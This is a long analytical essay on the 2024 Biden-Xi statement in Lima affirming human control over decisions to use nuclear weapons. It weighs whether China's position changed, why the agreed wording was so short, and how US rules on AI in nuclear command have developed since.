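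Unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which had run for 11 rounds since October 2019, are also evidence against a sudden reversal by China. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American side, said at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025), that the participants had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi then endorsed this principle. Kahl presented this as an achievement of the talks, but it also means that Chinese experts found the principle acceptable before Xi affirmed it. However, academics cannot commit a government, and China's official statements at the United Nations had concerned weapon systems in general, not specifically the decision to use nuclear weapons.

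### Disclosure as a change

People who think China moved reasonably argue that, for a government that rarely discusses its nuclear command, saying something about it is itself a change. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies European security, described China as "uncommunicative in military affairs as a matter of principle" and was surprised to learn that the two rivals were discussing such things. On this view, a state's nuclear policy includes what it is willing to say in public and to affirm jointly with a rival. China's refusals to disclose its forces or give notice of launches were also policies, and it made a small exception to them in Lima.

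The reply works, but it makes the claim more modest. The evidence supports a change in what China would say about nuclear weapons and affirm jointly with the United States, but not in how it controls its weapons or what it plans to automate. Sullivan's statements fit the modest claim best. His remark in Lima that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI would have been odd if he believed that China had just abandoned such a plan. In the PBS interview, he conceded that the agreement was "relatively low hanging fruit" and stressed that it was China's first with the United States on AI and nuclear weapons. Chatham House also thought the statement mattered perhaps most for showing that major powers could agree on the subject.

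A stronger claim would require evidence that China gave something up by making the statement, which a government would be unlikely to do unless it meant what it said. China may have given up some closeness with Moscow. Sullivan's explanation is plausible, but he negotiated the agreement and has an interest in making it look hard-won.

By affirming human control, China may also have given up some useful ambiguity. Chang argued in his opinion piece that automation would help China deter an attack on its leaders, because killing them could set off a nuclear strike anyway. A government can get some of this benefit without building anything, by leaving its rivals unsure whether it has such a system. China probably gave up little of this uncertainty, because nobody can verify the Lima sentence and it arguably permits a retaliation system switched on in advance. American planners who already worried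 about such a system therefore had little reason to stop.

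## The case that the sentence changed nothing

Chinese officials say their nuclear policy has barely changed in sixty years. If they are right, Xi only put an old practice into words in Lima. Many Western sceptics also think that nothing changed. They argue that no leader wants to give a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons, so a promise not to do so requires no concession, and that nobody could tell if China broke it.

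### No first use and party control

The main parts of the Chinese argument predate Lima. Sun Xiaobo, who headed the foreign ministry's arms control department, said in Geneva four months before the meeting that China's nuclear policies were "highly stable, consistent and predictable" under both Cold War and present threats (*Remarks on Nuclear Disarmament*, 2024). The oldest of these policies is no first use. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) dates the pledge to 16 October 1964, the day of China's first nuclear test.

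Human control seems to be almost a by-product of no first use. A government that means to fire only after an enemy has hit it with nuclear weapons does not have to launch before incoming missiles land. Its leaders have time to confer, and its soldiers still have to fetch most of the warheads from storage.

The Communist Party's control of the weapons also suggests that the sentence changed nothing. SIPRI cites a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research body, that concluded a nuclear order would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* places launch authority solely in the commission's chairman, Xi, under what China calls the "Chairman Responsibility System", and argues that authoritarian leaders are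 even less inclined than others to let anyone or anything else decide. That may be right about Xi's instincts, but his sole authority is uncertain because China's April 2026 account of its nuclear command refers only to the commission.

Doctrine and party control make it likely that people controlled China's nuclear weapons in 2024, but they do not show that China had ruled out automation. No first use restricts when China may use nuclear weapons, not who or what gives the order, so a machine that fired only after detecting nuclear explosions on Chinese cities would keep the pledge. Such a machine would even have some appeal for a state that expects to be struck first, because the strike might kill the people who are supposed to order the reply. Party control is also compatible with automation, since Soviet leaders guarded their authority closely too and still built Perimeter.

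### What China had already said about military AI

The most direct evidence of continuity is a December 2021 document from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also calls for humans to remain "the final subject of responsibility".

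The ministry did not define "relevant", so it is unclear whether the 2021 rule covers nuclear missiles. If it does, China accepted human control three years before Lima and in stronger terms, because the rule applies to the weapons themselves and calls for a way to stop them, while the Lima sentence applies only to the decision to use them. Otherwise, China first accepted human control at Lima.

The paper supports either reading. It never mentions nuclear weapons, and China submitted it to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs, which makes the narrower meaning more natural. But the ministry's first demand in the paper concerned "strategic security" and the global strategic balance, and diplomats rarely use those terms without nuclear forces in mind.

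China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 adds little. SIPRI quotes the ministry asking all countries, especially major ones, to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. SIPRI notes that neither document specified which weapons human control applied to, and it calls the Lima statement "an advance" in official recognition of norms for AI in nuclear systems.

The clause on military AI in general was familiar Chinese language, as Mao Ning's list of principles after Seoul showed. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* quotes the phrase "AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" from the White House readout, and the same words appear in China's 2021 position paper. So Washington published a Chinese formula about military AI, while Beijing published wording about nuclear decisions that American officials had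 been asking for. This looks like an exchange of phrases, though neither government has described it as one.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not treat Lima as a milestone. Its *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which summarised the ministry's record for the UN five months later, cited the 2021 paper and the 2023 initiative and repeated the rule about "relevant weapon systems", but mentioned neither Lima nor nuclear weapons. The omission can be read as evidence that the Lima sentence was nothing special to Beijing, or as a sign that Beijing did not want to be held to it.

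### Chinese scholars disagree

Chinese specialists disagree about the Lima statement. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is among the warmest about it. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun calls it an "important consensus" that drew "a clear red line" and laid a foundation for managing risk, which is odd language for a restatement of existing practice. Yet Sun also calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" and asks both governments to consider the benefits as well. Sun's red line therefore lies close to the launch decision and leaves considerable room for other uses of software.

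Jingdong Yuan surveyed Chinese writing on the subject and reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) that Chinese analysts still put fairly low trust in AI and regard human intervention as central in nuclear command. They worry about errors that nobody can explain, tampered data, and leaders who misjudge because they have too little time. If this is the general view among the people who advise the government, China agreed in the Lima sentence only to what its experts already wanted.

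Others see more use for AI. According to SIPRI, Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in a 2022 article that AI could make early warning more reliable, reduce misjudgement, and improve nuclear command systems and autonomous delivery platforms for nuclear weapons. But Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, wrote in 2025 that AI in nuclear control systems would be opaque and would leave leaders doubting the system's decisions in an emergency. Both positions allow a human to make the final choice, but they would lead to quite different command systems.

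The most interesting of these texts for the continuity argument is a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua, which SIPRI also summarises. They argued that AI could upset the nuclear balance without finding every Chinese missile, if American sensors and software tracked mobile launchers well enough that Chinese retaliation looked doubtful. Leaders would then feel pressure to strike early, or would build more dangerous weapons to make up for the lost deterrence, and the resulting arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI. Chen and Zhu did not predict this outcome, because they thought hardened silos and deception could ease the problem. But they described how circumstances might lead a cautious government to abandon its caution, which makes its existing practice weaker than a policy.

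Even no first use has had Chinese critics. Sha Zukang, formerly China's chief negotiator on the nuclear test-ban treaty, proposed changes to the country's nuclear policy at a symposium in Beijing in September 2021. The speech circulated on Chinese social media before the newsletter Pekingnology published it as *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*. Sha had retired and spoke for no one in office, but his speech shows that "highly stable" is the government's description and that informed people in Beijing can imagine a different policy.

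Yuan concludes that China's position on military AI, including AI in nuclear command, remains "ambivalent". Beijing explores the technology while declining to join declarations such as the one in Seoul, and some analysts think it wants to keep as much flexibility as it can. The Lima sentence fits that approach because it preserves nearly all of that flexibility.

### What Beijing wanted from Washington

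For most of 2024, Chinese diplomats wanted a different promise, that states would not use nuclear weapons first. In the Geneva speech, Sun Xiaobo said that the greatest strategic risk came from nuclear policies that allow first use. If he was right, Washington was asking about a lesser danger. The Lima sentence does not stop a president from using nuclear weapons first, provided that a human gives the order.

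Three days before the ministry posted that speech, it published the no-first-use initiative, inviting the other four recognised nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty or, failing that, to issue a political statement. Under the draft terms, each party would promise never to use nuclear weapons first against another party. The treaty would last indefinitely, but a state could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The draft has no inspection clause. China had circulated an earlier draft treaty in 1994.

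Li Bin, in *Why a Substantive and Verifiable No-First-Use Treaty for Nuclear Weapons Is Possible*, urged the US government to respond positively to the proposed treaty. Li's reasoning also suggests that outsiders could partly make up for the missing inspections by looking at what a state builds, since some military programmes strengthen a no-first-use commitment and others undermine it. Alberque, in *China and No First Use: Distract, Deny, Delay*, thinks the proposal sounds reasonable only at first glance. The two disagree mainly about motive, and the text of the draft is not enough to settle that.

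In the speech, Sun Xiaobo also called on the United States to lower the alert level of its nuclear forces, stop deploying missile defences around the world and withdraw its nuclear weapons from other countries. Yuan adds that Beijing has sought agreements against using AI-enabled weapons to attack another state's strategic forces, but the 2021 position paper Yuan cites for this contains no such proposal. A ban of that kind would address the fear that Chen and Zhu described.

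There is no sign that Xi obtained any of these things in Lima. In May 2024, Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* had reported both the American request for a pledge on AI and the Chinese request for a treaty on first use, but neither government's account of the Lima meeting links the two or includes an American promise about first use. Five days after the meeting, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian again accused the United States of raising the role of nuclear weapons in its strategy, according to TASS's *China slams US nuclear policy for undermining global stability*. China had apparently given Washington the sentence without getting the promise it most wanted, so either Xi made an unusual concession or he did not think he was conceding anything.

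### The sceptics' argument

Western sceptics think Xi conceded nothing, and they can explain why in the terms economists and political scientists use for unenforced promises. Suppose a landlord asks applicants whether they will pay the rent on time. Everyone says yes, including those who plan not to pay, so the landlord learns nothing. Game theorists call this cheap talk. If the landlord instead asks for a deposit of three months' rent, an applicant who expects to default has more to lose by agreeing than one who expects to pay. Willingness to pay the deposit is a costly signal, which helps the landlord tell the two apart.

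The Lima sentence is more like an assurance any government could easily give than a commitment that requires sacrifice. According to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, Sullivan himself called it a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, takes it as welcome evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a launch. But the wider the consensus, the less a government gives up by joining it. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* likewise judged a nuclear agreement far easier to reach than one on autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads, because armies have real plans for those weapons that they would have to give up.

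China's response to other American proposals supports the sceptics. At arms control talks in November 2023, US officials suggested that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to avoid clashes in space. Six months later, Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate that China had declined a follow-on meeting and had not replied substantively, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. Launch notification would have required China to tell the US about every launch, and the US could have checked whether it did. None of the three proposals concerned AI, so China's response to them is not direct evidence about its launch systems, but it does show that Beijing was more willing in 2024 to accept a statement than a commitment the US could check.

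Biden had about nine weeks left in office and could hardly press for a second step. Dawn reported that Xi used the same meeting to offer to work with Trump's team on a smooth transition. A sceptic would say that Xi gave up nothing by agreeing to a sentence that would soon be forgotten. The timing is harder to interpret than that, though. The Center for AI Policy thought that Trump might hold back from an agreement of this kind in order to bargain with it, and Xi could have done the same by saving the sentence for Trump. The choice of president matters only if the sentence was worth something, and in that case Xi would have done better to wait. Sullivan's account of a negotiation lasting about a year also makes a last-minute gesture to Biden unlikely.

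MacCarthy and Schonander accept most of the sceptics' premises but do not dismiss the statement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a commentary for Brookings, they argue that each government had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control, whatever the other did, and that only the "timing and context" of the announcement were up for negotiation. They offer no evidence from inside either government, but their account explains how talks could take so long over something neither side opposed. It also makes the landlord comparison slightly unfair. A landlord and a dishonest tenant want different things, whereas Washington and Beijing may both have preferred that neither automate its launch decision. When interests overlap like that, cheap talk can be honest because neither side gains by lying.

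The weakest premise in the sceptical case is that no leader will ever want to hand over the decision. That is plausible for 2024, but less safe for a crisis in which one side believes the other can find its missiles and kill its leaders within minutes, the situation that Chen and Zhu worried about. A promise that was easy to make can become hard to keep. The Lima sentence might therefore restrain someone one day, but nobody will learn whether it does until a leader is tempted to hand over the decision.

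### Can an uncheckable promise reassure?

Even if the sentence changed no policy, it might have made each side less afraid of the other. Chatham House called it "helpful" because it reduced concerns that major nuclear powers might consider automating launch decisions. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* called it an "excellent policy decision".

There may not have been much fear for the sentence to reduce. Sullivan said in Lima that he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. On the Chinese side, Yuan finds some agreement among experts that there is no clear indication that any nuclear-armed state intends to apply AI or autonomous systems to its nuclear weapons. Chinese writers worry a great deal about American AI that could find submarines and mobile launchers, but the Lima sentence does not address that. Chatham House cites no official on either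 side who felt safer afterwards.

If some fear did exist, the sentence should have reduced it only to the extent that China was less likely to make the statement if it was secretly automating its launch decision than if it was not. Suppose an American analyst put the chance of such a programme at 10 per cent before Lima, which is odds of 1 to 9. The odds after the statement are those odds multiplied by the probability that China would make the statement with such a programme, divided by the probability that it would do so without one.

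If an automating China would have been just as willing to affirm human control, the ratio is one and the estimate stays at 10 per cent. If it would have been half as willing, perhaps because officials disliked lying in their president's name, the estimate falls to just over 5 per cent. If it would have been a twentieth as willing, perhaps because the statement came with inspections, the estimate falls to about half of one per cent. These numbers are invented, but people who argue over whether the sentence was cheap talk are arguing about this ratio, which is one for pure cheap talk. The ratio for the Lima sentence was probably somewhat below one, since a government that wanted to keep its options open could have gone on saying nothing.

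These figures may not matter to a military planner. Planners who prepare for the worst ask what an adversary could do, and they would plan for an automated Chinese launch system whether its probability was 5 per cent or 10 per cent. A promise that cannot be checked can therefore lower a rival's estimate of that probability without changing the worst case it plans for. Worst-case planning drives much of an arms race, so this limits the force of Chatham House's defence of the sentence.

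China's no-first-use pledge is the closest thing to a test of whether such a statement matters, because Beijing has repeated it since 1964 and nobody can verify it either. It has not ended American suspicion. James Acton, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested in The New York Times in 2013 that China might be rethinking the pledge, and drew rebuttals from a Chinese major general and an American scholar of the Chinese military. In his response, *Debating China's No-First-Use Commitment* (2013), Acton warned that the United States and its allies would probably view any shift as provocative, "rightly or wrongly". That warning also shows that the pledge mattered, because withdrawing it could not provoke anyone if it had no effect on expectations. *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* (Mount 2024), a report for a nuclear research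 centre at Nagasaki University, defends the value of such declarations between these two countries in particular.

For decades, analysts who believed China's no-first-use pledge could point to the country's small arsenal and to warheads stored apart from their missiles. American doubts have grown as China has built more silos and early-warning satellites, although the wording of the pledge has not changed. A promise about software has no comparable visible evidence to support it, so the Lima sentence should reassure a suspicious planner less than the no-first-use pledge once did.

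Beijing would dispute this measure. Sun Xiaobo told the Geneva conference that transparency about policy means more than transparency about capability, and that a state which publishes its warhead numbers while keeping a first-use policy is making a threat. By that standard, a leader's statement of intent is meaningful reassurance. American officials hold nearly the opposite view, which is why they spent 2023 and 2024 asking for notifications and hotlines. The two governments could therefore publish the same sentence and disagree about how much they had given each other.

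Scholars who study how rivals build confidence use a standard somewhere between these views. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, and does not think they need enforcement or verification to be useful. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing draws on the Cold War negotiations between Washington and Moscow. Wu concludes that regular dialogue and openness about military modernisation helped the superpowers avoid miscalculation, and wants China to learn from this. The Lima sentence is voluntary and non-binding, but it disclosed nothing about either country's systems and created no channel between the two governments. By Lonergan's definition it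 is at most the beginning of a confidence-building measure, and Wu's evidence suggests that regular contact matters more than any single text.

The sentence may have had more effect inside the two governments than between them. According to Yuan, the major nuclear powers are pursuing AI for nuclear command partly because each assumes that the others are doing so. An officer who used that argument to propose automating the launch decision itself would now have to argue against a position the country's own president had affirmed in public. That would be awkward in Washington and probably more so in Beijing. Unlike reassurance, this effect does not require either government to believe the other. But it is a guess, since neither government has published anything about such a debate.

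## Why the wording was so short

According to Jake Sullivan, American and Chinese officials spent about a year negotiating the thirteen words about human control that both governments published after the Lima meeting. Neither government has released a draft, so outsiders have to reconstruct the talks from press reports, official lists of meeting attendees, and the later recollections of a few participants, nearly all of them American.

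### From Woodside to Geneva

On 11 November 2023, four days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, the South China Morning Post reported that a deal was ready. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the "control and deployment" of nuclear warheads.

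Other journalists doubted that there would be a pledge. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, wrote that he would be "shocked" by one and had heard only of a possible working group on AI. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* reported his view that Beijing wanted the group as a place "to complain about tech controls". The presidents made no such pledge. They affirmed the need for government talks on the risks of advanced AI, and Asia Times saw no clear sign in the post-summit statements that a joint declaration was near.

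The report may still have had some basis. Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, said that the White House was interested in engaging China on limits to AI in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). That fits Sullivan's recollection of a negotiation lasting more than a year, though it does not show that China had seen a text. If the rumoured pledge was a real proposal, it had narrowed considerably by the Lima meeting. It no longer covered drones, and "control and deployment" had become "the decision to use".

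The talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed on them in Beijing in April. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led an American team that also included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, also lists officials on his team from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

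Neither list includes a defence ministry or the armed forces, so officially no organisation that runs an early-warning system or a missile force took part. The agenda was also modest. An American official said beforehand that the two sides would explain how they defined "risk" and "safety" and would issue no joint statement, according to Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*. When reporters asked whether nuclear weapons would have priority, another official would not "prejudge any specifics", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

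The meeting lasted seven hours. Two years later, four attendees gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomy account of it. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, the Chinese treated worries about runaway AI as academic, and the conversation soon turned to US export controls. This is consistent with the official summaries, as the Chinese one records a "stern stance" on American restrictions and the American one records concern about China's misuse of AI.

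Whether the delegations discussed nuclear decisions is harder to establish, because neither official summary mentions nuclear weapons and the press accounts conflict:

- The Japan Times (2024) reported that both sides, with about nine officials each, stressed a wish to prevent nightmares such as "a computer-triggered nuclear war".
- The Washington Times reported the Chinese refusal to limit AI in nuclear forces that people often cite as proof of Beijing's resistance.
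- An agency report in Dawn after Lima stated that the talks "are not believed to have touched on" nuclear decision-making.

Perhaps the delegations discussed nuclear danger in general and the Americans restated their policy, but nobody negotiated a text. The absence of military officials makes this guess more likely. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) still proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future rounds.

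The Washington Times also reported, without citing a named official, that the United States wanted three things from talks with China on AI: a "risk hierarchy" for military AI, an exchange of information on how each side tests its systems, and a Chinese commitment to keep humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command and control. Only the third appeared in the Lima statement, in a narrower form that covered just the decision to use nuclear weapons.

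### One channel closes, another stays open

The two governments had a separate channel for arms control, through which China's Sun Xiaobo had met the State Department's Mallory Stewart in Washington in November 2023. On 17 July 2024 Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said Beijing would "hold off" on another round because American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the sales Washington had approved since the November meeting, including $375 million of military electronics and support over the winter, $300 million of F-16 parts on 5 June, and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions (which circle an area before attacking) on 18 June. The State Department replied that tying the talks to Taiwan "undermines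 strategic stability".

Taiwan cannot be the whole reason, because China had turned down a second meeting before the June sales. Bonnie Jenkins told the Senate in May that China had refused. On 7 June Pranay Vaddi, the senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, said that China had "shown no interest" in the American proposals and had rejected a follow-up (Vaddi (2024), in *Adapting the U.S. Approach to Arms Control and Nonproliferation*).

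In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, Kulacki (2024) thinks both sides left the November meeting disappointed. The Americans had hoped to learn about China's present and future nuclear forces, and a senior US official complained that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese apparently saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". Unofficial talks in Shanghai four months later went little better, and one long-standing Chinese participant said afterwards that he had "lost heart".

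Beijing kept talking to Washington about AI while it refused to talk about arms control. Six weeks after the suspension, Sullivan flew to Beijing on the first visit by a US national security adviser in eight years. From 27 to 29 August he spent more than eleven hours with Wang Yi and also met Xi and Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. The two sides agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "in due course", according to CGTN (2024), a Chinese state broadcaster. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), Sullivan listed AI, counternarcotics and military communications as unfinished work from Woodside.

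In his accounts since leaving office, Sullivan mentions only the Geneva round of talks. If there was no second round, the two sides probably drafted the sentence through his own contacts with Wang. He told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart had "teed up" the AI talks for the two presidents, but did not describe how the sentence was written.

Little is known about the last weeks before the statement. China declined to endorse the Seoul document in September. Nover noted that a Biden memorandum in October barred American agencies from using AI to get around existing nuclear launch procedures, so the United States had its own written rule by then. Trump won the election on 5 November. In Lima a reporter remarked that officials had obviously negotiated the sentence in advance, and Sullivan did not dispute it. Sullivan's accounts do not include the date on which the two sides settled the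 wording or describe an earlier version.

### Four explanations

Most subjects in a readout get only a sentence or two, which explains some of the brevity. It doesn't explain why nothing longer accompanied the sentence, such as an annex, a definition or a plan for further work. There are four plausible explanations. China may have refused anything that resembled arms control or opened its command system to questions. Both militaries may have wanted freedom to use AI in warning and advice. The two sides may have had no shared definition of human control and no time to write one. Or a short sentence may have seemed easier for the next US administration to keep.

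The explanations for the short wording overlap a good deal. The table lists what the sentence omits and shows whether each explanation would predict each omission.

| Missing from the sentence | China avoided arms control and questions | Militaries wanted freedom to use AI | No shared definition or time | Easier for the next administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, advice and execution | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
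| A definition of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting or inspection | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| A promise of further work | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The missing definition, which commentators mention most, therefore doesn't help in choosing among the explanations for the short wording. The lack of a promise of further work is more helpful. Negotiators who run out of time usually agree to continue, and two militaries protecting their software would lose nothing by agreeing to another meeting. A government that feared being drawn into arms control would avoid such a promise, and an outgoing administration that could not commit its successor might avoid it too.

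The explanation with the best testimony is that China was wary of arms control and of questions about its weapons. Sullivan told The Times that the Chinese "naturally view" any American initiative involving limits on a capability as "a trap". Vaddi and Jenkins described China's refusals in public when they happened, and Lin confirmed the suspension. What happened to the American wish list also fits, because an exchange of testing information would have required China to disclose something and the Lima sentence did not. However, the link between these attitudes and the wording is an inference, since no participant has described Beijing striking out a longer text.

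There are two objections to this explanation. Paul Dean's public request in May 2024 had covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China may have had little to remove. China was also open to some nuclear agreements, since it proposed its no-first-use treaty that same summer. But that draft had no inspection clause, which suggests that Beijing objected mainly to disclosure, and the explanation is stronger if it is limited to that objection.

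**Freedom to use AI in warning and advice.** American officials wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), Chhabra warned of "strategic surprise", meaning an adversary might adopt the technology faster, and urged agencies to experiment now. But he was speaking about military and intelligence work in general and did not single out nuclear warning.

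The United States also had little need for a narrow sentence. The broader formula it had accepted in 2022 requires people to stay involved but does not ban AI from any stage, so the Pentagon could keep developing decision-support systems under it. If one side narrowed the Lima text to preserve its freedom of action, it was probably China. The evidence for this is one newspaper's paraphrase of Chhabra, and no named Chinese official has given this reason.

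The Geneva agenda supports the explanation that the two governments had no definition of human control and no time to agree on one. If officials were still explaining what they meant by "risk" and "safety" in May, they were a long way from defining human control over a launch decision, and the right experts were not at the talks. Vaddi had also given a reason to keep the wording general. In January 2024 he said that for AI, space and cyber there was no "great baseline of information" on which to propose formal agreements, according to the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*The U.S. Arms Control Agenda*, 2024). He pointed instead to political declarations, in which states can accept "rules of the road" for technology they do not yet understand well.

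A shortage of time is a less convincing explanation, because the two sides had about a year and Sullivan alone had 14 hours of meetings in Beijing. His account to The Times suggests that Beijing chose to go slowly. He said Xi and Wang accepted the need for cooperation in principle but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a process that would "play out over time".

The lack of a definition of human control didn't require a short statement, since the three Western governments wrote a longer formula in 2022 without defining it either. Before the Geneva talks, China specialists saw the obstacle as political. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that China's policy community favoured keeping humans in the loop, but that the leadership found the topic "politically unappealing". Jeremy Chan of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought that China shared the norm but might hold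 back a statement because of its other disputes with Washington (GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*).

Sullivan said in Lima that he hoped others would carry the work forward and that his team's job was to set up the new administration as well as it could. He later recalled urging Trump's incoming team to pick up the AI dialogue. These remarks show that he cared about the handover, but he doesn't give it as a reason for the statement's wording in any of them.

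The dates also weaken the case that the handover to Trump explains the wording. Dean asked for a statement of the same scope in May 2024, when Biden was still running for re-election. A longer political statement would have bound Trump no more than the short one did, although people would have been more likely to notice if he dropped a promise of regular talks. The handover might explain why the Americans did not press for such a promise in the last eleven days, but it does little to explain why the sentence itself was so short.

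### What would tell them apart

China may have wanted to avoid disclosure or to keep its military free to use AI. Either motive would have led to nearly the same Lima text, but the two would have led to different responses to other proposals. Launch notification would have required disclosure without limiting AI, so a military that wanted only to protect its use of AI had no reason to object, yet China did not take up the proposal. The nuclear clause in the Seoul document covers the steps before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not call for disclosing numbers, notifying other states or allowing inspections. A government that feared only disclosure could have accepted it, but China did not endorse it either.

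Taken at face value, the two refusals suggest that China wanted both to avoid disclosure and to protect particular uses of AI. The evidence for the first motive is much stronger. American officials proposed launch notification as a separate measure and twice complained publicly that China would not engage with it, whereas the Seoul clause was one part of a long document that Beijing declined without explanation.

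The Americans also seem to have asked for little on this subject. Sullivan explained in Lima that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", according to the White House transcript. Most likely, Washington asked for a principle that required no disclosure because it had seen China turn down everything that did, and Beijing then had no reason to add to it. This account combines Sullivan's testimony with an inference about Chinese motives, and a Chinese participant might give a different one.

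Dated drafts of the statement would test these explanations. A long American draft from the summer of 2024, with the clauses on warning and execution crossed out by the Chinese side, would revive the argument about military freedom. Competing definitions of human control in the margins would support the idea that the two sides could not agree on what it meant. If the text was longer on 4 November than on 16 November, the election mattered more than the public record suggests. If the thirteen words were already written when Sullivan left Beijing in August, neither a lack of time nor Trump's victory can explain why the wording was so short.

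## Whether the sentence limits AI in either country's nuclear forces

On the public evidence, the Lima sentence does not forbid anything that either military does or plans to do, so neither president appears to have given up a current or planned use of AI by affirming it. Neither government has announced a plan to let software decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and almost every use of AI that officials discuss is for the warning, advice and communications around that decision. This conclusion is more certain for the United States, which publishes many of its rules, than for China, whose command system outsiders know mainly through satellite images, drills and journal articles.

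### American rules

When Biden met Xi, the United States already had two rules broader than the Lima sentence. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In October 2024 the White House made nearly the same rule binding on federal agencies through a framework on AI in national security, published alongside a presidential memorandum, NSM-25. The framework prohibited using AI to remove the human from those actions.

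Congress adopted a third rule in December 2024, as Section 1638 of the annual defence authorization act. It makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). One safeguard is the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to execute a president's decision, so people must deliberately do something, such as enter a code, before it is carried out. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) presented this as common ground between Biden and China. But Section 1638 only loosely matches the Lima sentence, which concerns the decision itself rather than the steps that follow it.

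Section 1638 also supports the use of AI in early-warning networks, strategic communications and planning. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the provision's purpose as allowing AI in the warning system while people keep the final authorization. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the provision.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 and "associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the October 2024 framework, but the framework was the main guidance that accompanied NSM-25. NSPM-11 also orders a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, presumably to replace the framework. The presidential ban on removing the human has therefore almost certainly lapsed.

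Little suggests that the administration did this to automate nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 never mentions nuclear weapons. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), criticizes NSM-25 for imposing "ideological mandates" and making the armed forces dependent on single vendors. Critics also focused on other matters. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the US privacy group EPIC, objected to the loss of protections for civil rights and privacy. The administration seems to have dropped the nuclear rule along with a document it disliked for other reasons. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, which could contain a replacement.

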